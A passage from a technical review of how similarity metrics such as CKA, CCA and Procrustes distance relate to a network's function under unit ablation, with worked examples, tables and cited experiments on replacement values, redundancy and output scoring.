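Another difficulty is that most researchers use these metrics to compare separately trained networks, whose units do not correspond. In an ablation test, every unit keeps its place, so a researcher could subtract $Y_g$ from $X$ entry by entry and get a meaningful distance without any of these metrics. Without centring, this distance would even detect the silencing of a unit with constant activation, which the metrics miss. It could therefore outperform all of them in the ablation test and still be useless for comparing separately trained networks.

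## Why similarity and function can come apart

In the 2024 ablation test, the similarity metrics tracked linear decodability more closely than they tracked the network's own performance. Theoretical work from 2022 to 2026 helps explain why. The metrics give weight to activations that the downstream network may ignore, and many different sets of activations can support the same function.

### Moving a group of images

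In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) looked for changes that lower CKA a great deal without affecting classification. Their construction treats a layer's centred activations as a cloud with one point per image. A share $\rho$ of the points stays in place, and all the others move the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and altered clouds approaches

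$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the remaining points, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. The participation ratio $D$ measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of units if the variance is spread evenly across all directions.

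The limit does not depend on the direction of the shift. After a large shift, almost all the variance of the altered layer lies along one direction, which only distinguishes the images that moved from those that stayed. CKA gives high-variance directions the most weight, so the layer's other directions barely affect the score.

Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart along one axis, and then moved one cube in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although the distances within each cube had not changed. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these two cubes.

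Davari and colleagues then used a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network and recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. A linear classifier fitted to these activations classified about 91 per cent of the images correctly. They then shifted the activations for one whole class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, yet a single linear classifier was still more than 90 per cent accurate on both. Shifting the activations for only one of the 10,000 images also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the shift was very large.

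Such a shift can also leave a trained downstream network's output unchanged, as long as the next layer's weights are at right angles to it. For example, if a layer of 512 units feeds directly into ten class scores, shifts along at least 502 independent directions don't change the scores.

Ablation can cause the same kind of shift. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on trucks, which make up a tenth of the images, and 0 on everything else, so its variance is 9. Suppose the layer also has 20 other units, each with a variance of 1, and that none of the units are correlated. Ablating the truck unit moves the representation of every truck image by 10 along one axis and lowers CKA to 0.44. How much accuracy falls depends on the unit's outgoing weights, and it doesn't fall at all if those weights are zero.

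Davari and colleagues also altered whole networks. They trained the CIFAR-10 network further so that the CKA scores between its layers approached chosen values, with a second term in the loss to keep its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers as similar as possible by CKA, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy stayed above 85 per cent. In one altered network, the training had pushed part of a single class away from the other images. This is the kind of shift described in the theorem, although the loss had no term specifically for producing it.

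CKA can also be high when networks have little in common. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. Their early layers scored as fairly similar, but the filters looked very different, and the features were not equally useful when tested with linear probes.

The altered networks show that CKA does not always reflect function, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not occur in many applications, and they recommend using several metrics together. All the weights in their altered networks could also be adjusted, unlike those in a network under ablation.

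### An average over decoders

Davari and colleagues found changes that CKA registers but a classifier does not. Harvey and colleagues (2024) worked out what CKA and CCA measure in terms of decoding. They start with a target $z$, which assigns one number to each of the $n$ images, and look for the weights $w$ with which a linear decoder best recovers $z$ from $X$:

$$\max_w \;\; \tfrac{1}{n}\, z^{\top}Xw \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^{\top}G_X w.$$

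The first term rewards agreement between the decoder's output and the target, and the second penalises large weights or large outputs, depending on the matrix $G_X$. A decoder for $Y$ has weights $v$ and a matrix $G_Y$ of the same kind. If $w^*$ and $v^*$ are the best weights for the two layers, the dot product of $Xw^*$ and $Yv^*$ measures how well the decoders agree on that target. Harvey and colleagues proved that the average agreement over targets is

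$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = \operatorname{Tr}[K_X K_Y], \qquad K_X = \tfrac{1}{n}\,X G_X^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

If $G_X$ is the identity matrix, the penalty applies to the size of the weights, and the average rescaled to a maximum of 1 is linear CKA. If $G_X$ is the covariance matrix $C_X$, the penalty applies to the size of the decoder's output, and the rescaled average is the mean of the squared CCA correlations. If $G_X$ is $C_X + \lambda I$, the penalty is that of ridge regression, and the average equals the sum of the squared correlations in regularised CCA, the form of CCA used in the ablation test.

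The average is over random targets whose values on different images are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It doesn't use class labels, so a target that separates cats from dogs counts no more in advance than an arbitrary division of the same images. The penalty then determines how strongly each target affects the score, because a decoder with limited weights produces larger outputs for targets that follow high-variance directions.

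In the four-unit layer, we can compute these weights using four targets, each following the activation of one unit. When the intact layer is compared with itself, each target's contribution to the agreement under CKA's penalty is proportional to its unit's squared variance. The squared variances are 64, 16, 4 and 1, so the targets have weights of 64/85, 16/85, 4/85 and 1/85. Under CCA's penalty, all four targets have equal weight.

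| Target follows | Share of total in CKA | Share of total in CCA | Used by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit of variance 8 | 75% | 25% | no |
| unit of variance 4 | 19% | 25% | no |
| unit of variance 2 | 5% | 25% | no |
| unit of variance 1 | 1% | 25% | yes |

Ablating the smallest unit reduces agreement on its target to zero but lowers CKA's total only from 85 to 84. The classifier depends entirely on that target, which accounts for 1 per cent of the total.

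This suggests a possible explanation for the ablation result, though neither Harvey's team nor Hayne's tested it. CKA and CCA cover every target that a linear decoder could recover, while the downstream network uses only some of them. If an ablation removes information about many targets, the score falls and a new probe will often lose accuracy. The network's accuracy falls only if the ablation affects information that its own weights use.

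The decoders in the formula also adapt to each representation, as a newly trained probe does, so their outputs can still match even when removing a duplicated unit disables the network.

The explanation is incomplete, because the probes in the ablation test decoded classes rather than random targets. A layer could lose its class information while keeping most of the information that random targets depend on. The proof also covers only linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers for future work. They suggest averaging over targets chosen for the networks being compared, instead of random ones. The average agreement then becomes $\operatorname{Tr}[K_X K_z K_Y]$, where the matrix $K_z = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$ describes the chosen targets. If the inference is right, a score restricted to targets that the network uses should track ablation damage more closely than ordinary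 CKA does.

Procrustes distance has a looser connection to decoding. Harvey and colleagues proved that if it is small between suitably normalised representations, the average difference between the decoders' outputs is small too. But that average can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the two layers is spread over many dimensions. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, but a small value limits only the average difference, so the decoders can still differ greatly on the one target that a classifier needs.

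### The same function with different hidden layers

The results on decoders concern what can be read from fixed representations. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Braun and colleagues instead fixed the function and analyzed which representations could produce it. They studied two-layer linear networks, where the hidden representation of an input $x$ is $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Applying an invertible linear map to the hidden layer and cancelling it in $W_2$ changes the representation but not the outputs.

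Braun and colleagues described all the weights that minimise the squared error on given training data, and distinguished four types of solution. One is the general solution, and each of the other three minimises a sum of squares as well as the error.

| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the combined map $W_2W_1$ | almost arbitrary |
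| Minimum representation-norm | hidden activations and $W_2$ | unique up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | $W_1$ and $W_2$ | unique up to rotation or reflection |

In networks of the general and least-squares types, the hidden activations can be arranged in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on the training data. Such representations are called task-agnostic because the similarities between images depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has. In the two minimum-norm types, the training data alone determine those similarities. Linear CKA compares these similarities, so it would give a perfect score to two networks of the same minimum-norm type that learned the same task. Networks of different minimum-norm types generally do not match, even if they compute the same function.

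The function can also change while the representation stays the same, because changing $W_2$ with $W_1$ fixed can alter the outputs but not the hidden activations. In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equivalent solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Prediction quality depended mainly on the types of solution, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

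To see whether nonlinear networks have the same freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST. They then changed its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. They also used changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly. Such changes include adding units with no outgoing weight, duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

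The last of these changes can reverse the result of an ablation test. If the units in the four-unit layer are ReLUs, multiplying the smallest unit's activation by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 raises its variance from 1 to 16 without changing the function the classifier computes or the damage each ablation does. Silencing that unit still lowers accuracy by 40 points, but CKA after the ablation is now 0.497 instead of 0.994. Across the four ablations, the Spearman correlation between distance and damage changes from −0.77 to +0.77.

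Units with no outgoing weights can lower CKA between networks that compute the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong, irrelevant noise spread over very many units, CKA cannot exceed roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a ten-dimensional signal and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.03.

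Trained networks may use little of this freedom. Braun and colleagues showed that a linear network does not need a task-specific representation to perform well on new data or to be robust to input noise. It does need one to be robust to weight noise, since the expected loss under such noise is lowest only for minimum representation-norm solutions. In the MNIST networks, rescaled units and units with no outgoing weight also made accuracy more sensitive to weight noise. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights could lead networks towards task-specific solutions.

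In one such case CKA follows function exactly. Consider a minimum weight-norm linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The combined map $W_2W_1$ has singular values $s_i$, each of which is the strength with which the network passes on one direction of the input. The weights into and out of the matching hidden direction both have size $\sqrt{s_i}$, so the direction has a variance of $s_i$ and contributes $s_i^2$ to the variance of the output. If a researcher silences that direction, the CKA formula gives

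$$\text{CKA}^2 = 1 - \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

which is also the share of the output's variance that remains. The metric works here because the network uses its directions in proportion to their activity. In the four-unit classifier, the only unit that affects the output is the least active one. The result applies to hidden directions and not generally to single units, which can be arbitrary mixtures of those directions.

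### When high similarity is enough

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Two representations of an input are similar in the paper's strict sense if neither adds information about the input once the other is known. They are functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the correct answer once the other is known. If the input fully determines the answer, a representation that adds no information about the input can't add any about the answer, so strict similarity implies functional similarity.

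Two networks can both classify well but have dissimilar representations, because they may keep different details of their inputs. As an extreme case, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of representations have exactly the same function, and are aligned by one of the theory's own criteria, yet their linear CKA tends to zero.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* restricts the permitted maps to a family, such as all linear maps, to move from information in general to information that a particular kind of decoder can use. With this restriction, the proof of sufficiency assumes that each representation is a deterministic function of the input, that the family contains maps that convert each representation into the other without loss, and that combining two maps from the family gives another map in it. Functional similarity also allows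 a conversion layer between one network's activations and the other's output layers, as in model stitching.

The four-unit example does not meet the requirement of lossless conversion, because the three remaining units are uncorrelated with the silenced smallest unit and cannot reconstruct its activation. The paper's representational similarity score is the share of variance that each layer can reconstruct in the other, using the lower of the two values. In this example it is 14/15, or 0.93. The paper's functional score is the accuracy after conversion divided by the original accuracy, which is 50/90, or 0.56, if the other units carry no information about cats and dogs. A CKA of 0.994 therefore does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the reconstruction is perfect.

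No similarity threshold below 1 would guarantee that ablation has preserved the network's function. If the smallest unit had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, and a larger outgoing weight to compensate, ablating it would leave a similarity score of 0.9993 but still reduce the classifier to chance accuracy.

A network can fail an ablation test even when a linear map can perfectly reconstruct the original layer from the ablated one. Suppose a layer has two identical units and the rest of the network uses only one of them. If that unit is ablated, a linear map can restore its activations from the copy, so the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem correctly implies that a network with this map added after the ablated layer could still do the task. The trained network fails because it has no such map and its weights are fixed.

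Such near-misses were uncommon in the paper's experiments on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the representational score approached 1, so did the proportion of pairs that kept at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy after conversion. Many pairs with low representational scores were also functionally similar. These results are reassuring for layers produced by training, but they may not hold for ablated layers, because ablation can create layers that training would not.

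The link between CKA and the reconstruction score is only empirical. In fully connected networks, CKA correlated closely with the reconstruction score under rotation and uniform scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$). The paper leaves convolutional networks out of this comparison because CKA ignores positions within a feature map, which the conversion layers for those networks take into account.

### The same score with a different organisation

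Comparing the information available in two representations does not show how that information is distributed among the units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) varied this distribution by training small convolutional networks on MNIST, some with an extra loss term that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. The units in these networks formed separate groups specialised for particular digits, while most units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to different degrees. Both kinds of network were about 98.5 per cent accurate.

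With 20 networks of each kind, CKA relative to the ordinary networks averaged 0.976 for both groups. Procrustes similarity also did not differ significantly between the groups. Bertram and colleagues proposed a measure that compares how the units are arranged according to their responses. It was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the networks with specialists. The groups also differed in which units contributed to each class and in how strongly units with the same preferred digit were connected.

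These differences are mostly in internal organisation, and CKA is designed not to detect them when a rotation can undo them. The clearest functional difference was on heavily blurred digits, where mean accuracy was 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks and 28.2 per cent for the others. Because that gap is small, the experiment is stronger evidence that CKA fails to detect the roles of single units than that it fails to detect large differences in behaviour.

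The organisation of the units matters more under ablation. Silencing a group of units that specialise in one digit would probably greatly reduce performance on that class, while silencing an equally large group in an ordinary network might reduce performance on several classes. Bertram and colleagues did not test this, but they compared small samples of neurons with whole populations recorded from the retina and visual cortex of mice. CKA between sample and population was close to its maximum when the sample contained only about 5 per cent of the neurons, even if they were chosen at random.

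One of their comparisons also limits the claim that the metrics follow decodability. They sampled neurons from the mouse visual cortex in two ways, either spread across the range of response patterns or concentrated in a few clusters, and classified visual stimuli by the most similar neural responses. For moving gratings, accuracy was 0.80 with the spread-out sample and 0.20 with the clustered one, while the correlation-based metrics stayed near their maximum for both. Evidently, an average over many possible targets can stay high despite a large loss on the one a researcher tests, even when the test uses a decoder rather than the downstream network.

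## What damage after ablation does and does not measure

The ablation test uses damage to the trained network as ground truth, but silencing a unit can cause no damage even when the network needs the information that unit carries. Damage also depends on what value replaces the silenced activations, how the researcher scores the output, and whether later layers are allowed to adapt.

### Redundant channels

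Suppose two channels of an image classifier, A and B, respond to cats in the same way. On a picture of a cat, each adds 0.6 to the cat score, and the classifier outputs "cat" if the score is above 0.5. With both channels intact, the score is 1.2. Silencing either channel alone leaves 0.6, so the output is still "cat" and each channel looks unimportant. Silencing both leaves a score of 0, and the classifier no longer recognises any cats.

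Leavitt and Morcos warn that this kind of redundancy can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a property the network needs is unimportant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small language model built from units with an explicit logical form. The model used the features that its readable units tracked, although each of those units was redundant on its own.

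The usual response is to silence groups of units. Adding two channels that the classifier does not use, C and D, shows how this affects a test of similarity metrics. All four channels have a variance of 1. A and B are identical, and no other pair is correlated.

| Silenced channels | Cats recognised? | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.029 | 0.943 |
| C | yes | 0.268 | 0.913 |
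| A and C | yes | 0.293 | 0.866 |
| C and D | yes | 0.586 | 0.816 |
| A and B | no | 0.586 | 0.577 |

Removing any single channel causes no damage, so a test on single channels would give no information about either metric. Among the six pairs, only removing A and B together causes damage, and the Spearman correlation between distance and damage is 0.77 for CKA and 0.63 for Procrustes distance. CKA does better here because A and B are copies that together form a direction with twice the variance of C or D, and CKA gives extra weight to high-variance directions. Procrustes distance is the same for removing A and B, which disables the classifier, as for removing C and D, which the classifier does not use.

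Finding the right groups is harder than silencing them. A layer of 64 channels has 2,016 pairs and about 20 million billion groups of 20. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, gives this growth in the number of possible groups as one reason why few studies search over them. Silencing random groups helps only when a signal has few copies. A random half of the 64 channels includes both A and B about 25 per cent of the time, but all five copies of a signal only 2.6 per cent of the time. A researcher could instead silence channels with correlated activations together, although later layers may use two correlated channels differently.

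Another option is to remove a direction, which takes a signal out of every unit that carries it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes this for an 80-layer language model. If $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1, the ablation replaces the activations $h$ by

$$h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The model showed the behaviour under study, called derailing, on 21 of 50 test items. It derailed on 9 when the fitted direction was removed and on 19 when a random one was removed. With the fitting and test items swapped, the counts were 23 for the intact model, 5 without the fitted direction and 23 without a random one. The experiment removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers could have added it back if it had been removed at only one.

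Later components can hide damage in other ways. Mueller and colleagues describe attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between words, that matter only after a researcher ablates an earlier head. Ablating groups of units chosen within one layer cannot rule this out. The same problem could arise in image classifiers such as ResNets, where skip connections carry activations past some layers.

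In convolutional networks, it may still be reasonable to ablate single channels when the output of interest is one class. Zhou and colleagues found that damage to single classes was more concentrated along channels than along random directions, but the difference was small for overall accuracy. A direction fitted to a particular signal might do better than either, but their random rotations did not test that.

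### The value that replaces the activation

Ablation removes the information in a unit, but it may also give the next layer an input it never received in training. This is why Mueller and colleagues object to setting units to zero, which may not be a unit's usual activation. Suppose a unit varies between 4 and 6. Setting it to 5 or 0 removes all its information, but setting it to 0 also shifts the input to every unit it feeds.

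Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose a working model that separates the two effects. If a researcher replaces a unit's activation by a constant $c$, the damage is

$$\Delta(c) = \Delta_{\text{information}} + \Delta_{\text{disruption}}(c).$$

A constant carries no information about the input, so the first term is the same for every $c$, and any difference in damage between two constants must come from disruption. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) applies a related idea by searching for the constant that does the least damage. If the working model is right, that smallest damage is an upper limit on the damage caused by losing information.

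Pochinkov and colleagues tested four replacements for the activation of a unit inside an attention head: zero, the unit's mean, its most common value (the peak), and values resampled from other inputs. They ablated units in three language models and one vision transformer, repeating each ablation with three random selections of units. The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, after they ablated half the units.

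| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

In Mistral, accuracy fell by 12 points when activations were replaced with zeros and by just under 9 when they were replaced with peak values. Under the working model, this means more than a quarter of the damage from zeros was disruption. In the vision transformer, the differences between zero, mean and peak replacement were not statistically significant. Resampling did by far the most damage, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, and values from ordinary pictures might do less.

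Other results from language models also suggest that the choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Setting these heads to zero lowered performance on the problems by 40.6 per cent, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3 per cent. The standard deviations were about 6, so the difference is not clear. Setting five random heads to zero lowered performance by 6.0 per cent. However, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more components to perform well when zeros replaced the discarded parts.

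All these numbers come from transformers, and the evidence from convolutional networks suggests the opposite. Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing fractions of the channels in CIFAR-10 networks and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, which they computed separately for each position of each channel. They published this comparison as curves, without a table of values.

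The difference probably comes from the activation function. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of the attention units they studied had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so zero, mean and peak were nearly the same number. After a ReLU, a channel is never negative and may be at zero for most images. For example, a channel might have an activation of 10 on trucks, which are a tenth of the images, and 0 on everything else. Its mean would be 1, a value it never takes, whereas 0 is its normal response to a picture without a truck. Zero is also the channel's peak, so zero ablation, the most common kind in convolutional networks, is the same as peak ablation here. This favours zero ablation for the image classifiers in the metric tests, provided the researcher silences units after the ReLU.

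CKA, Procrustes distance and mean CCA centre the activations, so they give exactly the same score whether a researcher fixes a unit at 0, at its mean or at 1,000. They therefore cannot measure disruption that depends on the constant. In Mistral, the same distances would have to predict a loss of 12 points with zeros and 9 with peaks. If this disruption differs between groups of units, it adds variation to the damage that centred metrics cannot detect, which lowers their correlation with damage. The constant that does the least damage therefore gives these metrics the fairest test. The researcher could also measure distance without centring, but this would count harmless shifts that the next layer's constants had cancelled.

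Resampling changes the distance too, because the replacement values vary. In the layer with four uncorrelated units of variance 8, 4, 2 and 1, suppose a researcher replaces a unit of variance $v$ by its activations on randomly chosen other images. Over many images,

$$\text{CKA} = 1 - \frac{v^2}{85}, \qquad \text{Procrustes distance} = \frac{2v}{15}.$$

Replacing the largest unit's activations with resampled values instead of zeros lowers CKA from 0.497 to 0.247 and raises Procrustes distance from 0.634 to 1.067. For the smallest unit, CKA falls from 0.994 to 0.988 and Procrustes distance rises from 0.068 to 0.133. Both the distance and the damage depend on the replacement, so a correlation found with zeros may not hold with resampled values. As a precaution, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main ablation experiments on language models, using means as the replacement values.

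### Scoring the output

A researcher can score the damaged output by whether the top answer is correct (top-1 accuracy), by the rank of the correct class, or by how far the whole set of probabilities has moved. A common measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{p'_c},$$

where $p_c$ and $p'_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ before and after ablation. It is zero only if no probability has changed. Another measure, cross-entropy, uses only the correct class and equals minus the logarithm of its probability.

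In the following invented example, the picture shows a cat, and three ablations change the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck".

| Ablation | Cat, dog, truck | Rank of "cat" | Cross-entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| P | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Q | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.204 |
| R | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.283 |

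P and R are equally harmful by accuracy, and Q does no harm. R is the most harmful by rank, followed by P. Q is about 40 times as harmful as P by divergence, even though the classifier still gives the right answer after Q and a wrong one after P. A metric that ordered the ablations P, Q, R from smallest to largest change would agree perfectly with the order by divergence, have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with rank, and have no correlation with accuracy.

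The choice of measure can also change how real ablations rank. When Pochinkov and colleagues silenced 90 per cent of the attention units in RoBERTa, accuracy was 11.2 per cent with zeros and 7.6 per cent with values resampled from random tokens. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, gave the opposite order, at 12.99 for zeros and 11.32 for resampled values. Both gaps were well outside the variation between random selections of units. In Mistral, replacing activations with mean values gave better accuracy than zeros but worse cross-entropy, though the difference in cross-entropy was small. These models were severely damaged, and the two measures agreed more closely when 50 per cent of the units were silenced.

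A continuous score also helps when channels are redundant. Silencing channel A lowers the cat score from 1.2 to 0.6 without reducing accuracy. If the classifier uses a logistic function to convert the score's margin over the threshold into a probability, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.52, and cross-entropy rises. Cross-entropy would also stay the same, however, if the channels were completely interchangeable copies and a later layer passed on only the larger of the two.

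The researcher also has to choose where to measure. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually silence a feature at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, and the token was the same in any two of them for only 13.9 per cent of features. When Noël measured at each autoencoder's own tokens, 7.6 per cent of the variance in the measured effects came from differences between autoencoders on particular features. With the same tokens for all six, this share was indistinguishable from zero.

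The choice of images could matter for an image classifier in the same way that the choice of tokens does for a language model. If a researcher measures the damage from ablating each channel only on the images that activate it most, the damage scores for two channels come from different images, while the similarity metric uses one fixed set for both.

Noël also found that dividing the effect by the size of the intervention could reverse a comparison on the same data. Suppose one ablation removes activations of size 5 and lowers accuracy by 10 points, and another removes activations of size 2 and lowers it by 6. The larger ablation does more damage in total but less per unit of size, 2 points compared with 3. Distances from the intact layer also tend to grow with the size of an ablation, so dividing only the damage by size would probably lower the correlation between a metric's distances and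 the damage.

An ablation test supports claims only about the output it scored. Accuracy is the relevant measure if someone uses CKA to argue that two networks classify pictures equally well. Arguing that the networks respond to pictures in the same way requires divergence, because two networks can be equally accurate and still assign very different probabilities.

### Reliance and recoverability

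A drop in accuracy after ablation shows how much the network's fixed weights depended on the silenced units, but the information those units carried may still be available elsewhere in the layer. Cho, Lee and colleagues designed an ablation around this distinction in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026).

They showed networks pictures of 1 to 30 black and white dots. From the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they trained one linear decoder to recover the number of dots and another to recover the proportion of white ones. They also found the directions in which the layer's activations varied most with each quantity, one direction for number and two for proportion. To see how much the number decoder relied on the proportion directions, they removed those directions and ran the decoder again without retraining it. If the columns of $V$ are the removed directions and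 $\mu$ is the mean activation, the decoder receives

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - VV^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

This fixes the layer's activation along those directions at its mean, so the decoder loses the variation without receiving a shifted input.

Ablation raised the number decoder's average error from 1.27 to 3.24 dots in AlexNets trained on ImageNet, and from 1.85 to 5.07 in untrained AlexNets. Both errors remained below 7.48, the error from always answering with the middle number. Cho and colleagues state that this damage measures how much the decoder relied on the removed directions, not whether a new decoder could recover the number.

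The angle between the number direction and the plane of the two proportion directions gives some idea of what a new decoder could recover after that plane is removed. In the trained AlexNets, the angle averaged 31.6 degrees, so removing the plane leaves $\sin 31.6° = 52$ per cent of the signal along the number direction. A new decoder could compensate by learning larger weights, as long as there was little noise. In the untrained networks, the angle was only 5.8 degrees, so 10 per cent of the signal would remain, which would be much harder to use.

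Cho and colleagues then edited the activations of AlexNet and 11 other pretrained networks to change the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction. After each edit, they retrained the decoders on the edited activations and held them fixed during the ablation. A wider angle reduced the damage but had little effect on the decoders' accuracy before ablation. Reliance can therefore change while decodability stays almost the same. The study used one trained network of each architecture, so its results describe these 12 networks and are not a statistical test.

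As a control, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, to check that the damage comes from these particular directions and not from losing any two. This control is easy to pass because AlexNet's layer has 43,264 dimensions. Two random directions contain on average only about 0.005 per cent of the layer's variance, so removing them should hardly affect any decoder. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to proportion but have as much variance as the ones under study. Tests of similarity metrics can have the same problem, because random groups with the same number of units may contain much less activity than the chosen groups.

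Cho and colleagues also left out networks whose decoders had learned nothing useful. In AlexNets trained on shuffled labels, the number decoder's error before ablation was 9.20, worse than if it had always given the middle answer. Ablation raised the error by another 2.30, but this increase doesn't show a loss of useful information, because the decoder had none before ablation. An ablation test on image classifiers should likewise leave out classes that the intact network cannot recognise.

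Cho and colleagues' experiment has an important limit as ground truth because the fixed decoder was not part of AlexNet. Nobody had trained AlexNet to count dots, and they did not measure damage to its classification of photographs. The results distinguish reliance from recoverability for a decoder, but finding out what AlexNet itself relies on would require running its remaining layers.

A network can adapt far more when it is retrained after pruning than when only a new decoder is trained. In *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues started with a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 and removed the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero. They retrained the remaining weights, and repeated both steps until about 1.5 per cent of the weights were left. The pruned networks classified about as accurately as the original, and some were more accurate.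 The researchers then compared each layer of the pruned networks with the same layer of the original. In the middle layers, SVCCA and PWCCA fell to a little over 0.3, while CKA was at least 0.75 in every layer.

If recovered accuracy is the ground truth, CKA matched it more closely than the CCA measures did. But retraining can produce a different solution with the same accuracy, so the low CCA scores could reflect a real change. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities, because no one compared the networks' features directly.

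In the same study, a second network's accuracy on pictures of house numbers tended to fall as pruning continued, but its CKA scores followed much the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. At the output layer they ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 network, which had kept its accuracy. The high CKA scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore not good evidence that CKA follows accuracy, although the loss of accuracy on house numbers was small enough that a metric could miss it and still be useful.

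Damage with fixed weights is the right measure for understanding how a particular trained network works. Accuracy after retraining is more useful when the aim is to remove units to save computation, since the network will adapt before anyone uses it. A metric may track one of these and not the other. Failing to track damage with fixed weights should count as an error only if someone has used the metric to make a claim about the trained network.

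### From a damaged copy to another network

Researchers mostly use similarity metrics to compare separately trained networks, which differ in many ways that ablation does not produce. Ablation only removes information from a network, whereas two separately trained networks may each have features the other lacks. For example, a network that never had a channel for fur may recognise cats by their ears and be just as accurate.

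If ablation leaves CKA between the original network and the damaged copy at 0.994 but reduces the copy's accuracy to chance, then a CKA of 0.994 does not guarantee similar performance. One such pair is enough to refute the general claim, because the damaged copy is also a network. Ablation cannot show how often separately trained networks form such pairs.

A good correlation is harder to transfer. Let $d$ be the unsquared Procrustes distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. If A and B are the same layer in two separately trained networks and $B_g$ is B with a group of units silenced, then

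$$|d(A,B) - d(B,B_g)| \;\le\; d(A,B_g) \;\le\; d(A,B) + d(B,B_g).$$

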